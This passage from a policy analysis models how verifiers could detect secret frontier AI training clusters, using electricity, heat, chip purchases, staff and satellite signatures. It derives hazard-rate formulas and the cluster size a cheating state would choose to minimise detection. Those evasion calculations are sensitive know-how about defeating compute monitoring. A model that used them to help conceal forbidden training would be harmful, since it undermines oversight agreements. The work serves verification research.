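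The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about what governments could achieve together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because giant data centres are hard to hide and sellers keep records of their customers. But the remaining 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times what a nine-month run of 10^27 FLOP requires. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate by the project that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before an agreement could divert between 0.1 and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents of the same stock.

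Chip smuggling provides some evidence on how purchases come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through 2025 in breach of US export controls, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court documents and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, although most of the allegations remain unproven. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of all diversion had come to light, with a range of 10 to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

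Two alleged schemes, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the diverted compute that Epoch AI lists. Large schemes may attract more attention, or a few of them may dominate the trade. At least one mechanism favours the first explanation, since a broker told reporters that an order worth $120 million was big enough to trigger a compulsory on-site inspection by Nvidia.

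Trade statistics can expose a flow of hardware even when no single sale looks suspicious. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. That $3.2 billion gap is clear in national figures, but the chips for a 10^24 run would cost only a few million dollars, and no customs total is accurate enough to reveal a purchase that small.

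A cheater buys the chips once, so a longer run doesn't require more transactions. But investigators can return to the records years later, and Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender often uncovers earlier deals. The risk of detection from a purchase may therefore last well into a long run.

### Staff

A verifier can also question staff. Baker and colleagues class three of their six verification layers as personnel-based: whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. These need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

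As a cluster gets larger, the groups of people who might know about it grow at different rates. The number of construction workers and electricians depends mainly on how much there is to build, so a large site needs many of them. Most leave before training starts and they may not know what the building is for, but they can still report what they saw.

Some of the operations staff's work grows with the number of chips. At the failure rates in Meta's training runs, a cluster of 1,000 chips would have an interruption every three or four days, which a very small team could handle, while one of 100,000 would have about 80 a day. But every site needs guards, managers and someone on duty at night, whether it has 1,000 chips or 50,000.

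The number of researchers a project needs depends much more on its difficulty than on the size of the cluster. Adjusting the training recipe takes the same expertise on a small cluster as on a large one. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and report a common belief that only a few hundred are critical to frontier work. They think the field is small enough that governments could keep track of a significant fraction of its leading researchers. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) similarly distinguishes the few people who can design and train frontier models from the much larger workforce that serves the models to users and maintains the data centres. A secret training project has no customers to serve, so it would need far fewer staff than an AI company.

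Headcount therefore grows more slowly than the number of chips. If a is the number of people that any project needs and b is the number of extra staff per chip, the total is

S = a + bN,

and a 1% increase in chips raises the headcount by bN / (a + bN) per cent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a project needs 200 people regardless of size and one technician for every 500 chips. It would employ 220 people with 10,000 chips and 400 with 100,000. Ten times the hardware would need less than twice the staff. At the smaller size, 1% more chips would add only 0.09% more people; at the larger size, 0.5%.

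This applies to a cluster in one place. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a small team could in principle train a model inside a single secure site, but that installing and running equipment at hundreds or thousands of sites would take many more people. The paper also recommends rewarding whistleblowers and cites the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, passed by the US Senate, which would pay people for reporting export violations. But a reward offered by one country does not easily reach an insider in another, especially one working for a foreign government.

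Because headcount grows slowly with cluster size, it helps a verifier catch smaller clusters. A cheater who shrinks the cluster to avoid satellites still needs most of the same researchers, and has to keep them quiet through a longer run. How often insiders talk can be estimated from the record of past secret programmes.

### How the signatures compare

The table sorts the signatures by how they grow and when they arise. Some don't fit clearly under "once" or "continuing". A cooling tower, for example, appears once and stays in view for years, but a hundredth photograph of it adds much less information than the first, unless the equipment has changed or the analysts have improved.

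| Signature | Who can observe it | Growth with cluster size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | utilities, on-site inspectors | almost proportional to chips, less for newer chips | continuing, while the chips run |
| Waste heat | infrared satellites, drones, ground sensors | almost proportional to power | continuing, while the chips run |
| Cooling equipment, generators, substation | satellites, aircraft | uneven; most distinctive above about 10 MW | arises once, then stays visible |
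| Building work | satellites, permit offices | roughly proportional on large sites, slight on small ones | once |
| Chip purchases and payments | chipmakers, customs, banks, investigators | roughly proportional to computing power bought | once, but records last |
| Construction staff | interviewers, whistleblower programmes, intelligence agencies | rises with the amount of building | once, but memories last |
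| Operations staff | interviewers, whistleblower programmes, intelligence agencies | less than proportional | continuing |
| Researchers | interviewers, employment monitoring, intelligence agencies | slight | continuing |

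## How a small continuing risk adds up to a probability of detection

A power load or a talkative employee can expose a secret project on any day it runs. Statisticians describe this risk with a *hazard rate*, h, the chance of detection per unit of time given that nobody has detected the project yet. At a hazard rate of 0.2 per year, a project that is still secret has about a 0.4% chance of being detected in the coming week.

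### From a hazard rate to a probability

To find the chance of detection over a run of T years, divide the run into n short intervals. The chance of detection in each is about hT/n, so the chance of escaping is 1 − hT/n. The project stays secret only if it escapes every time, which has a probability of

(1 − hT/n)^n.

As the intervals get shorter and n grows, this approaches exp(−hT), where exp(x) means e^x and e is about 2.718. That is the *survival probability*. The probability of detection is the remainder:

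P = 1 − exp(−hT).

With a hazard rate of 0.2 per year and a run of 2.5 years, hT is 0.5 and P is 39%. Multiplying 20% by 2.5 would give 50%, which is too high because a project that the verifier catches in the first year can't be caught again in the third. Over six years, the same mistake would give 120% instead of the correct 70%.

A hazard rate of 0.2 per year gives an 18% chance of detection within a year, rather than 20%. A verifier who catches 20% of projects in their first year has a hazard rate of −ln(0.8), or 0.22.

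The quantity hT is the *cumulative hazard*, H. If the hazard rate changes during the run, H is the rate added up over time, and the probability of detection is still 1 − exp(−H).

| Cumulative hazard H | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.7 | 50% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 2.3 | 90% |
| 4.6 | 99% |

### Several ways to catch the same project

A verifier would use several methods at once. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* compares its ten methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. If the methods work independently, a project has to escape all of them, so the survival probabilities multiply:

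exp(−h1T) × exp(−h2T) = exp(−(h1 + h2)T).

The hazard rates therefore add. If satellites contribute 0.1 per year, power records 0.06 and insiders 0.04, the total is 0.2.

Adding the hazard rates of different methods overstates the chance of detection when the methods share a weakness, as satellite images and power records do. Suppose two methods have an average hazard rate of 0.2 per year each. If they are independent and always work at that rate, together they have a 63% chance of detecting a 2.5-year run. Now suppose instead that each method has a rate of 0.4 per year at half of all possible sites, and that neither can detect a run at the other half. The average rates are the same, but the chance of detection falls to 43%, and it can't exceed 50% however long the run lasts.

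When the hazard rate is uncertain, a verifier who puts its average value into the formula will overestimate the chance of catching a cheater. The chance of escaping detection is exp(−H), and the average of exp(−H) over several possible values of H is always at least as large as exp(−H) at the average value.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a power meter at a known data centre whose operator secretly trains a model while claiming to do other work. A detector checks the meter's readings for the regular rhythm of training, in which power rises while the chips compute and dips while they exchange results. Against the most effective disguise in the study, the detector missed the training in 73% of five-minute observations. If the observations were independent, the chance of missing it in all 12 observations in an hour would be 2%.

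In fact, the test for a whole run caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. One reason for the gap is that this test requires stronger evidence than the test for a single observation. Another is that observations of the same run resemble each other. Some runs were visible most of the time, while about 25 of the 200 looked so innocent that the test would probably never have caught them.

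Those percentages imply a hazard rate of about 0.58 per hour in the first hour, 0.16 over the next five and 0.04 over the rest of the day. The rate fell because the meter detected the easiest runs early and the harder ones remained, not because the meter got worse. The same thing would happen in a search for hidden sites.

In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%. On a cluster of fixed size, that would nearly double the length of the run and give every other detection method almost twice as long to work.

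### How the hazard rate depends on cluster size

A simple formula for the hazard rate of a cluster with N chips is

h(N) = h0 + kN^α.

The *background hazard*, h0, does not depend on cluster size. It includes the risk that one of the researchers talks, since a small cluster needs nearly as many researchers as a large one. The other term covers the risk from traces that grow with the cluster. The constant k sets the level of this risk, and the exponent α (alpha) determines how steeply it rises with cluster size. Doubling the cluster multiplies this term by 2^α.

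The table shows what different exponents imply if the size-dependent term is 0.1 per year for a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The 0.1 is only for illustration.

| α | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 per year | 0.1 per year | 0.32 per year |
| 1 | 0.01 per year | 0.1 per year | 1 per year |
| 2 | 0.001 per year | 0.1 per year | 10 per year |

An exponent below 1 suits a trace that grows more slowly than the cluster, such as the number of operations staff. An exponent of 1 means every chip adds the same risk. This would be roughly true if each broken chip led to another parts order that a supplier might report.

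An exponent of 2 can arise when a sensor has to pick out a faint signal from random noise. The time it needs falls with the square of the signal's strength, so a signal ten times as strong takes a hundredth of the time to find. Near a detection threshold, the exponent can be higher. The success of Clymer's satellite classifier jumps too abruptly between 3.2 and 10 megawatts for any single power law to describe well.

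A real cluster leaves many traces, with different exponents. Those with the lowest exponents account for most of the hazard when the cluster is small, and those with the highest do when it is very large, so a single value of α is reasonable only over a limited range of sizes.

The exponent also differs from the size elasticity of the whole hazard, which is

α × kN^α / (h0 + kN^α).

With a background hazard of 0.05, a size-dependent term of 0.1 and an α of 1, the elasticity is 0.67, so 1% more chips raises the hazard rate by 0.67%. For a tiny cluster the elasticity is close to zero whatever α is, because nearly all the risk comes from the background.

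### Adding the risk from purchases and construction

The risk from buying chips and preparing a building depends on cluster size but not on how long the run lasts, so it needs a separate term. Writing this *one-off risk* as G(N), the full cumulative hazard is

H = G(N) + h(N) × T.

G is on the same scale as H, so the chance of detection from purchases and construction alone is 1 − exp(−G). A 10% chance corresponds to a G of 0.105.

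Consider a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that needs 0.79 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Suppose that G is 0.3, the background hazard is 0.05 per year and the size-dependent term is 1 per year, as in the table for an α of 1. Then

H = 0.3 + 1.05 × 0.79 = 1.13,

and the chance of detection is 68%. Purchases and construction alone would give 26%, and the run alone 56%.

In practice, the two terms are harder to separate. Sales records outlast the sale, so some of the risk from a purchase belongs in h. If a cheater holds its chips while waiting for better algorithms, the wait adds to H before training begins.

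### Shavit's calculation for sampling chips

The comparison of many chips used for a short time with fewer chips used for longer goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a 2022 language model. Shavit considered a verifier that knows who owns every chip but not what the chips are doing. Each chip would save a snapshot of part of the model in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips, and a snapshot from a forbidden run would expose the cheater.

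Suppose, as before, that the state owns M chips and uses N of them in the run, and that inspectors make s checks per year.

1. A chip in the run has saved at least one snapshot during a monitoring period of τ days with probability q = 1 − exp(−fτ), where f is the number of snapshots per day. With f at 0.1 and a period of 30 days, q is 95%.
2. A randomly chosen chip belongs to the run with probability N/M, so each check exposes the run with probability qN/M.
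3. Inspectors make s × T checks during the run, and the cheater has to escape all of them.

The probability of detection is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − qN/M)^(sT).

This has the same form as the earlier calculation with many short intervals. When the run uses only a small share of the state's chips, it is very close to

P = 1 − exp(−(qs/M) × N × T).

The hazard rate is thus (qs/M) × N, so α is 1, k is qs/M and there is no background hazard. The size of the cluster cancels out because N × T is the number of chip-years K, which the compute budget fixes. Halving the number of chips halves the chance of detection in each check, but the run then lasts through twice as many checks.

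The approximation is slightly off when the run uses a large share of the cheater's chips. If a cheater uses a fifth of its chips and faces a 90% chance of detection, spreading the same computation over a hundred times as long lowers that chance to about 87%. Shavit found a reduction of less than 5% in every case tested. Shavit also proved that a cheater gains nothing by using more chips for less time in the hope that many of them never save a snapshot.

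Shavit estimated how many checks such a scheme would need for a 90% chance of detection. To catch a year-long run of about 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to check 771 chips per year if the state owned 100,000 H100s, and 77,200 if it owned 10 million. Catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would take 60 checks among 100,000 chips, while catching one the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP) would take 24,300. These figures assume that the chips run at full speed. At a lower, more realistic utilisation, the same run occupies more chip-years and is easier to catch.

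Shavit assumed a world total of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 checks per year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Shavit's scheme covers only chips that the verifier knows about, and relies on supply-chain records to make sure there are no others. But the reasoning extends to a hidden cluster if every chip has the same small, independent chance ε (epsilon) of exposing it each day. A run of K chip-years then contains 365K chip-days, and the survival probability is

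(1 − ε)^(365K) ≈ exp(−365εK).

Again, α is 1 and only the chip-years matter. If each chip-day carries a one-in-a-million chance of detection, a run of 10^25 FLOP (790 chip-years) has a 25% chance of being detected, whether it uses 1,000 chips for 9.5 months or 10,000 chips for 29 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP has a 3% chance, and a run of 10^27 FLOP is almost certain to be detected.

The assumption of independence is the weak point, because chips in one building share a roof, a power supply and a group of staff. An analyst who overlooks one chip today will probably overlook all of them tomorrow. An α of 1 is a useful reference point for a hidden cluster, but there is no strong reason to expect exactly that value.

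### Hazard rates that rise or fall

Better sensors would raise the hazard rate during a long run. If the rate starts at 0.1 per year and grows by 28% a year, the chance of detection in an eight-year run is 92%, compared with 55% at a constant rate. In a one-year run, the improvement makes almost no difference (11% instead of 10%).

The cheater's methods may improve as well. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models secret nuclear programmes using an index of the gap between detection and concealment capabilities. When the two are equal, the probability of detection is 50%, and each point in the verifier's favour multiplies the odds of detection by about 1.5. That multiplier was chosen to match a 90% detection target in IAEA safeguards, so it reflects a goal more than a measured success rate. Nobody knows whether several years of AI progress would favour detection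 or concealment.

The hazard rate can also fall, most obviously when construction ends. A project might have a hazard rate of 0.6 per year during a year of building and 0.1 per year afterwards. If it trains for one year, its cumulative hazard is 0.7, an average of 0.35 per year over the two years. An analyst who applied that average to a project with one year of building and five of training would predict an 88% chance of detection, when the true figure is 67%. Keeping construction in G avoids this error.

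### Suspicion, proof and false alarms

The discussion so far has treated detection as a single event, but real verification usually begins with a suspicion. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno 2022) describes how the IAEA looks for indications of undeclared activity and then investigates and resolves them. If investigators can prove only a third of their correct suspicions, a hazard rate of 0.3 for suspicion gives a rate of only 0.1 for proof, and the proof comes later than the suspicion.

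The verifier may also need several clues before it acts. If independent clues arrive at an average rate of λ (lambda) per year, the chance of finding at least two during the run is

1 − exp(−λT) × (1 + λT).

The table uses a rate of one clue per year.

| Clues needed | Six-month run | 2.5-year run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 92% |
| 2 | 9% | 71% |
| 3 | 1% | 46% |

If detection requires more than one clue, the hazard rate starts at zero and rises as clues accumulate, so a short run has a much better chance of escaping. This holds when clues arrive at the same rate whatever the size of the cluster. If the rate is proportional to the number of chips, a short run on a large cluster produces as many clues as a long run on a small one, and the short run loses its advantage.

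Requiring more evidence before accusing someone can increase the number of false accusations. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models employers who plant honeypots, fake resources that attract disloyal insiders. Requiring a third suspicious interaction reduces false accusations if nothing else changes. But the employer then needs more honeypots to keep catching 99% of disloyal insiders, and the extra honeypots cause more false accusations than the stricter requirement prevents.

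Innocent sites also accumulate misleading clues over time, unless the verifier discards old ones. A site that produces an average of one such clue per decade has an 8% chance of accumulating at least three within ten years.

With continuous monitoring, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 1% of five-minute observations would raise almost three false alarms per day at every innocent site. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a study of sensors on individual chips, therefore reports false alarms per monitored hour and the share of time the monitor spends in alarm.

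Kimpson and colleagues limit false alarms with a running score that starts at 1. Each observation multiplies the score by a number that averages no more than 1 when the site is innocent, and the verifier raises an alarm only if the score passes 1,000. An innocent site then has at most a 0.1% chance of ever causing an alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Simulations of 2,000 days at innocent sites produced three false alarms, about as many as expected. The guarantee assumes that errors in different observations are independent. This may not hold at real sites, where some innocent equipment has a rhythm like that of training and could trigger the detector day after day.

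Investigators searching for hidden sites would have no meter to rely on. Suppose a verifier watches 670 data centres, roughly the number above 10 megawatts, and each one without a forbidden run produces 0.05 false leads per year. Investigators would get about 33 false leads a year. If one site did hide a forbidden run and had a hazard rate of 0.2 per year, only about one lead in 170 would be genuine. Accepting weaker evidence would raise the hazard rate, but this would help little if investigators could not keep up with the leads.

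### What a verifier should conclude from finding nothing

After several years without a detection, the verifier should think a secret project less likely, but by how much depends on the hazard rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a project exists shrink by the survival probability:

new odds = old odds × exp(−H).

Suppose a verifier starts with a 20% belief that a state has a secret project, or odds of 0.25. At a hazard rate of 0.2 per year, H reaches 1 after five years. If the verifier has detected nothing by then, the odds fall to 0.092 and the belief to 8%. It would take about 16 years in total without a detection for the belief to fall below 1%.

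That calculation treats the hazard rate as known. If there is instead an even chance that it is 0.4 or zero, the verifier's belief that the project exists is 12% after five years and never falls below 11%. The verifier should also become less confident that its methods can detect this project. If the project does exist, the chance that those methods cannot detect it has risen from 50% to 88%.

Nuclear inspectors have struggled with this uncertainty for decades. Pilat, Budlong-Sylvester and Stanbor write in *Expert Elicitation and the Problem of Detecting Undeclared Activities* that detection probabilities are well understood at declared sites, but that the effectiveness of measures against undeclared activity is uncertain. According to *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* (Listner, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2014), inspectors had long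 avoided estimating the chance of finding an undeclared site because they considered this impossible. The paper proposes four ways to estimate it, including analogy with known cases and a Bayesian method.

*How Much is Enough?* (2016) discusses how search theory could help inspectors decide where to look and when to stop, but does not offer a formal model. Navies developed the theory to find enemy vessels, and rescue services later adopted it. The paper also warns that inspectors who underestimate a state's abilities may miss its secret activities.

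A good formal record can also be misleading. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, notes that in four prominent cases the IAEA appeared to meet its official targets for timely detection while the countries concerned pursued illegal nuclear work. Inspections of declared sites add almost nothing to H if the violation is happening elsewhere.

New projects can also begin at any time. Suppose a state has a 2% chance per year of starting one, and each project runs until the verifier detects it, at a hazard rate of 0.2 per year. The verifier's estimate of the probability that a project is running then settles at 0.02/0.2, or 10%, and further years without a detection do not lower it.

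For short runs, T in the formula is the time the project was active, not the time the verifier has been watching. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. At a hazard rate of 0.2 per year, that adds only 0.016 to H, so even after five years without a detection, a verifier has almost no evidence from monitoring about whether such a run took place last spring.

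## The cluster size that minimises the chance of detection

More chips raise the hazard rate but shorten the run. A larger cluster makes detection less likely if 1% more chips would raise the hazard rate by less than 1%, and more likely if they would raise it by more than 1%.

The test assumes a fixed compute budget and a cheater who cares only about avoiding detection. A real cheater would also care about finishing early, the speed of the verifier's response and the severity of the penalty, but those concerns are easier to add once the simple case is clear.

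No published study of AI verification appears to derive this rule. Shavit's calculation comes closest. It shows that when inspectors sample known chips at random, a longer run on fewer chips barely changes the chance of detection, so there is no best cluster size.

### The elasticity rule

Leave aside the one-off risk from purchases and construction for now. With a run length of K/N, the cumulative hazard is

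H(N) = h(N) × K / N.

The budget K multiplies the result by the same amount at every cluster size, so it doesn't affect which size is best. The cheater wants the cluster size N that minimises h(N)/N, the average hazard per chip.

To find it, take logarithms:

ln H = ln K + ln h(N) − ln N.

Differentiating with respect to ln N gives the percentage change in H when the cluster grows by 1%:

d ln H / d ln N = E(N) − 1,

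where E(N) is the size elasticity of the hazard. If E is 0.6, then 1% more chips raises the hazard rate by 0.6% and shortens the run by 1%, so H falls by about 0.4%. If E is 1.5, H rises by about 0.5%.

When the hazard changes smoothly with size, a best size between the smallest and largest possible clusters can therefore exist only where E = 1 and E is rising with size. If E instead falls through 1 as the cluster grows, a cluster of that size is more likely to be detected than one slightly smaller or larger.

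Adding a chip lowers the average hazard per chip as long as the new chip adds less hazard than the current average. Economists use the same logic for production costs, where a factory's average cost per item is lowest when the next item costs exactly the average.

The rule works for any mixture of signatures. If several sources of risk have different exponents, E is the average of those exponents, weighted by each source's share of the hazard rate. Suppose that 40% of the hazard comes from researchers and doesn't depend on size, 30% comes from operations staff with an exponent of 0.5, and 30% comes from satellites with an exponent of 2. Then

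E = 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.75,

and the cheater would be safer with a somewhat larger cluster. A verifier can use the rule this way without knowing the whole hazard curve. It only needs a rough idea of which methods are most likely to catch a cluster of a given size, and how quickly each one improves as the cluster grows.

Ecologists have studied a very similar problem, in which an animal that feeds faster grows faster but often has to expose itself to predators. *The Many Faces of Fear* describes a rule by Gilliam and Fraser that animals should feed where the ratio of mortality to foraging rate, μ/f, is lowest. Replacing mortality with the hazard rate and foraging rate with the number of chips gives h(N)/N. Young bluegill sunfish behave roughly as the rule predicts, leaving open water for shallower places with less food when largemouth bass are present.

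*Dining in danger* uses the inverse ratio, a fish's energy gain divided by its mortality, to find how cautious the fish should be. This ratio measures lifetime reproduction exactly only in an unchanging environment, but it is still a good estimate in a varying one. Similarly, h(N)/N is the right quantity to minimise only if the hazard rate stays constant during the run.

The formula for the hazard rate also has a counterpart in *Climate warming causes life-history evolution in a model for Atlantic cod*, which adds a fixed mortality from disease and disaster to several other risks, including one that rises as a power of foraging effort. Survival is then the exponential of minus the total. None of this shows what the exponent is for a hidden data centre.

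### Exponents above, at and below one

With the hazard rate h(N) = h0 + kN^α, where h0 is the background hazard and the other term grows with the cluster, the cumulative hazard is

H(N) = K × (h0/N + kN^(α−1)).

The background part, h0/N, always falls as the cluster grows, because a shorter run gives insiders less time to talk. How the rest changes depends on the exponent α.

**If α is above 1**, the size-dependent part rises with the number of chips, and at some point it outweighs the saving in background risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives

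−h0/N² + k(α−1)N^(α−2) = 0.

Multiplying by N² and rearranging gives k(α−1)N^α = h0, so the best size is

N* = [h0 / (k(α−1))]^(1/α).

The compute budget does not appear in the formula. A cheater planning a run of 10^25 FLOP should use the same cluster as one planning a run of 10^27, and would finish in a hundredth of the time. The hazard rate at the best size does not depend on k either. It is always h0 × α/(α−1), which is twice the background hazard when α is 2. Better satellites would make the cheater choose a smaller cluster and run it for longer, at the same hazard rate.

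Without the background hazard, N* would be zero, and the cheater would do best with the smallest cluster that could hold the model, even if the run took decades.

**If α is exactly 1**, the part of H that comes from the size-dependent hazard is Kk at every cluster size, while the background part shrinks as the cluster grows. The largest available cluster therefore minimises the chance of detection, but it cannot bring H below Kk. If there is no background hazard, cluster size makes no difference. This is essentially the situation in Shavit's sampling scheme, where Shavit thinks a longer run is probably not worth the delay.

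**If α is below 1**, both parts of H shrink as the cluster grows, so the largest available cluster is again safest. In this case, with enough chips, the cheater could make H as close to zero as it liked, provided T = K/N continued to hold.

In the extreme case, the hazard does not depend on cluster size at all. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries, in which monitors uncover a secret programme at a constant average rate, whatever its size. One of the paper's illustrative examples has a rate of 0.0319 per month, or about 0.38 per year, which gives a 32% chance of detection within a year.

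At that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP would have a 95% chance of detection on 10,000 H100-equivalents, 26% on 100,000 and 3% on a million. Gan's own results show the same advantage for a fast programme. A country six months behind its rival takes 12 months to catch up in secret if it has the compute assumed in the main example, but 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the rival. Deterring the faster programme takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

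### A worked example

The parameters in this example are invented to show how the model behaves, and are not estimates of how well any verifier would do. Suppose a run of 10^27 FLOP needs 79,200 chip-years, the background hazard is 0.1 per year, and the size-dependent hazard is 1 per year for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The table gives the chance of detection for three values of α.

| Cluster size | Run length | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
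|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 58% | 79% | 96% |
| 31,600 | 2.5 years | 39% | 65% | 81% |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | over 99.9% | 55% | 23% |

The three columns agree at 100,000 chips because the example fixes the hazard rate there.

With an α of 2, k is 1/100,000², or 10^−10, and the best size is

N* = √(0.1 / 10^−10) ≈ 31,600.

At that size, the size-dependent hazard is 0.1 per year, equal to the background hazard, so the total is 0.2. Over 2.5 years, H is 0.50, which gives a 39% chance of detection. Clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 both have a 58% chance of detection. The smaller one has a hazard rate of only 0.11 per year but has to stay hidden for almost eight years, while the larger one finishes in under ten months but has a hazard rate of 1.1 per year.

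The curve is fairly flat near its lowest point. A cluster half or twice the best size has a 47% chance of detection instead of 39%, so a cheater has no strong reason to aim for exactly 31,600 chips. A verifier who believed these parameters should look for clusters of about 16,000 to 63,000 chips.

The best cluster size changes only a little with α, as long as α is well above 1. It is about 34,200 chips for an α of 1.5 and 36,800 for an α of 3. The chance of detection changes much more, from 50% to 28%, because a steeper curve through the same point at 100,000 chips gives smaller clusters a lower hazard. As α approaches 1, the best size grows without limit, reaching 100,000 chips at an α of 1.1 and about 194,000 at 1.05.

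The level of the hazard matters even more. If α stays at 2 but the size-dependent hazard at 100,000 chips is 10 per year instead of 1, the best cluster is 10,000 chips, with a run of almost eight years and a 79% chance of detection. If that hazard is only 0.1 per year, the best size is 100,000 chips and the chance of detection is 15%. Nobody knows this number to within a factor of ten, so a verifier can't yet use the model to estimate a real cheater's chance of detection.

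A cheater may be unable to use the best size. H has only one low point when α is above 1, so the cheater should then choose the closest size it can use. A cheater with only 10,000 chips faces a 58% chance of detection. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run on a fixed set of chips should last no more than about 11 months, as explained earlier. Finishing in that time takes 86,400 chips and carries a 54% chance of detection. A verifier is therefore more likely to face the slow, quiet run of 2.5 years if the agreement has also slowed progress in algorithms.

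When α is 1 or less, the supply of chips determines the cheater's choice of cluster size. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of all the computing power in China. These chips went to more than one buyer, and no secret project is known to have nearly that many.

If a cheater gathered the chips in one cluster, the chance of detection with an α of 0.5 would be 39% at the low end of the estimate (290,000 H100-equivalents), 27% at the median (660,000) and 18% at the high end (1.6 million). With an α of 1, it would be between 55 and 56% in all three cases, so extra chips would hardly help the cheater. These figures assume that clusters this large run without any loss of efficiency, so they understate the chance of detection for the largest one.

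### Adding the risk from purchases

A cheater who wants a larger cluster has to buy more chips and build a larger site. Suppose that the one-off risk G is 3 × 10^−6 for each chip. Buying 10,000 chips then carries a 3% chance of detection and buying 100,000 carries 26%. This number is invented as well. Writing g for the risk per chip, the cumulative hazard becomes

H(N) = gN + K × (h0/N + kN^(α−1)).

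For an α of 2, the derivative is zero when

N* = √(K × h0 / (g + K × k)).

With the numbers from the example, the cluster size that minimises the chance of detection is √(7,920 / 0.00001092), or about 26,900 chips instead of 31,600. The run lasts 2.9 years and the chance of detection is 44%. A cheater who ignored the one-off risk and used 31,600 chips would have a 45% chance of detection, which is only slightly higher.

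For an α of 1, the one-off risk makes a bigger difference, because it creates a best size where there was none before:

N* = √(K × h0 / g) = √(7,920 / 0.000003) ≈ 51,400.

The run takes about a year and a half and has a 67% chance of detection. At a million chips, which looked slightly safer than any smaller size in the table, the chance is now 98%. Even with an α of 0.5, the chance of detection is lowest at roughly 134,000 chips, where it is 68%. So the conclusion that a cheater should use every chip it can get holds only if it can buy the chips without much risk.

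Only the part of the one-off risk that grows with the cluster changes N*. If negotiating an illegal purchase carries the same risk for a thousand chips as for a hundred thousand, that risk raises H by the same amount at every cluster size and leaves N* unchanged.

The elasticity rule needs a correction too. The best size is now where

E(N) = 1 − N × G′(N) / (h(N) × T),

with G′(N) as the extra one-off risk from one more chip. The elasticity at the best size is therefore below 1. In the example with an α of 2 it is 0.84.

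With a one-off risk, the best size also depends on the compute budget. A short run has little continuing risk, so a cheater with a small budget gains more by buying fewer chips than by saving time. The table shows this for an α of 2, using the same hazard rates and risk per chip.

| Compute used | Best size, no one-off risk | Chance of detection | Best size with one-off risk | Run length | Chance of detection |
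|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 31,600 | 39% | 26,900 | 2.9 years | 44% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 31,600 | 0.5% | 5,100 | 57 days | 3% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 31,600 | 0.05% | 1,600 | 18 days | 1% |

For a run of 10^25 FLOP, using 31,600 chips would now carry a 10% chance of detection, about three times the minimum. Almost all of that chance would come from buying the chips, since the run would take only nine days.

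The runs in the last two rows are harder for a verifier to detect. Their clusters of 5,100 and 1,600 chips draw less than 10 megawatts, the level at which satellite images become reliable, and they run for only a few weeks, so the continuing hazard has almost no time to accumulate. For budgets this small, about half of the cumulative hazard comes from the purchase, before training starts, compared with about a seventh for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

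### Hazards that jump at a threshold

A smooth power law describes satellite surveillance poorly. Suppose instead that the hazard rate is a constant h_low for clusters smaller than a visibility threshold N_v, and a higher constant h_high for clusters at or above it.

Within each range, the hazard rate does not change with size, so more chips are always better. That leaves only two candidates for the safest cluster. The cheater can stay just below the threshold, with a cumulative hazard of about K × h_low / N_v, or use the largest cluster available, N_max, with a cumulative hazard of K × h_high / N_max. Staying below the threshold is safer if

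h_high / h_low > N_max / N_v.

Staying below the threshold gives a lower chance of detection only if crossing it would multiply the hazard rate by more than it multiplies the number of chips. If the jump in hazard rate is large, a cluster just above the threshold is the worst choice, because it is fully visible and the run takes almost as long as it would on the largest hidden cluster.

The main reason to take this version seriously is the satellite classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss. Its results would put the threshold near 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they don't include a hazard rate for clusters above or below it, so the rates here are invented.

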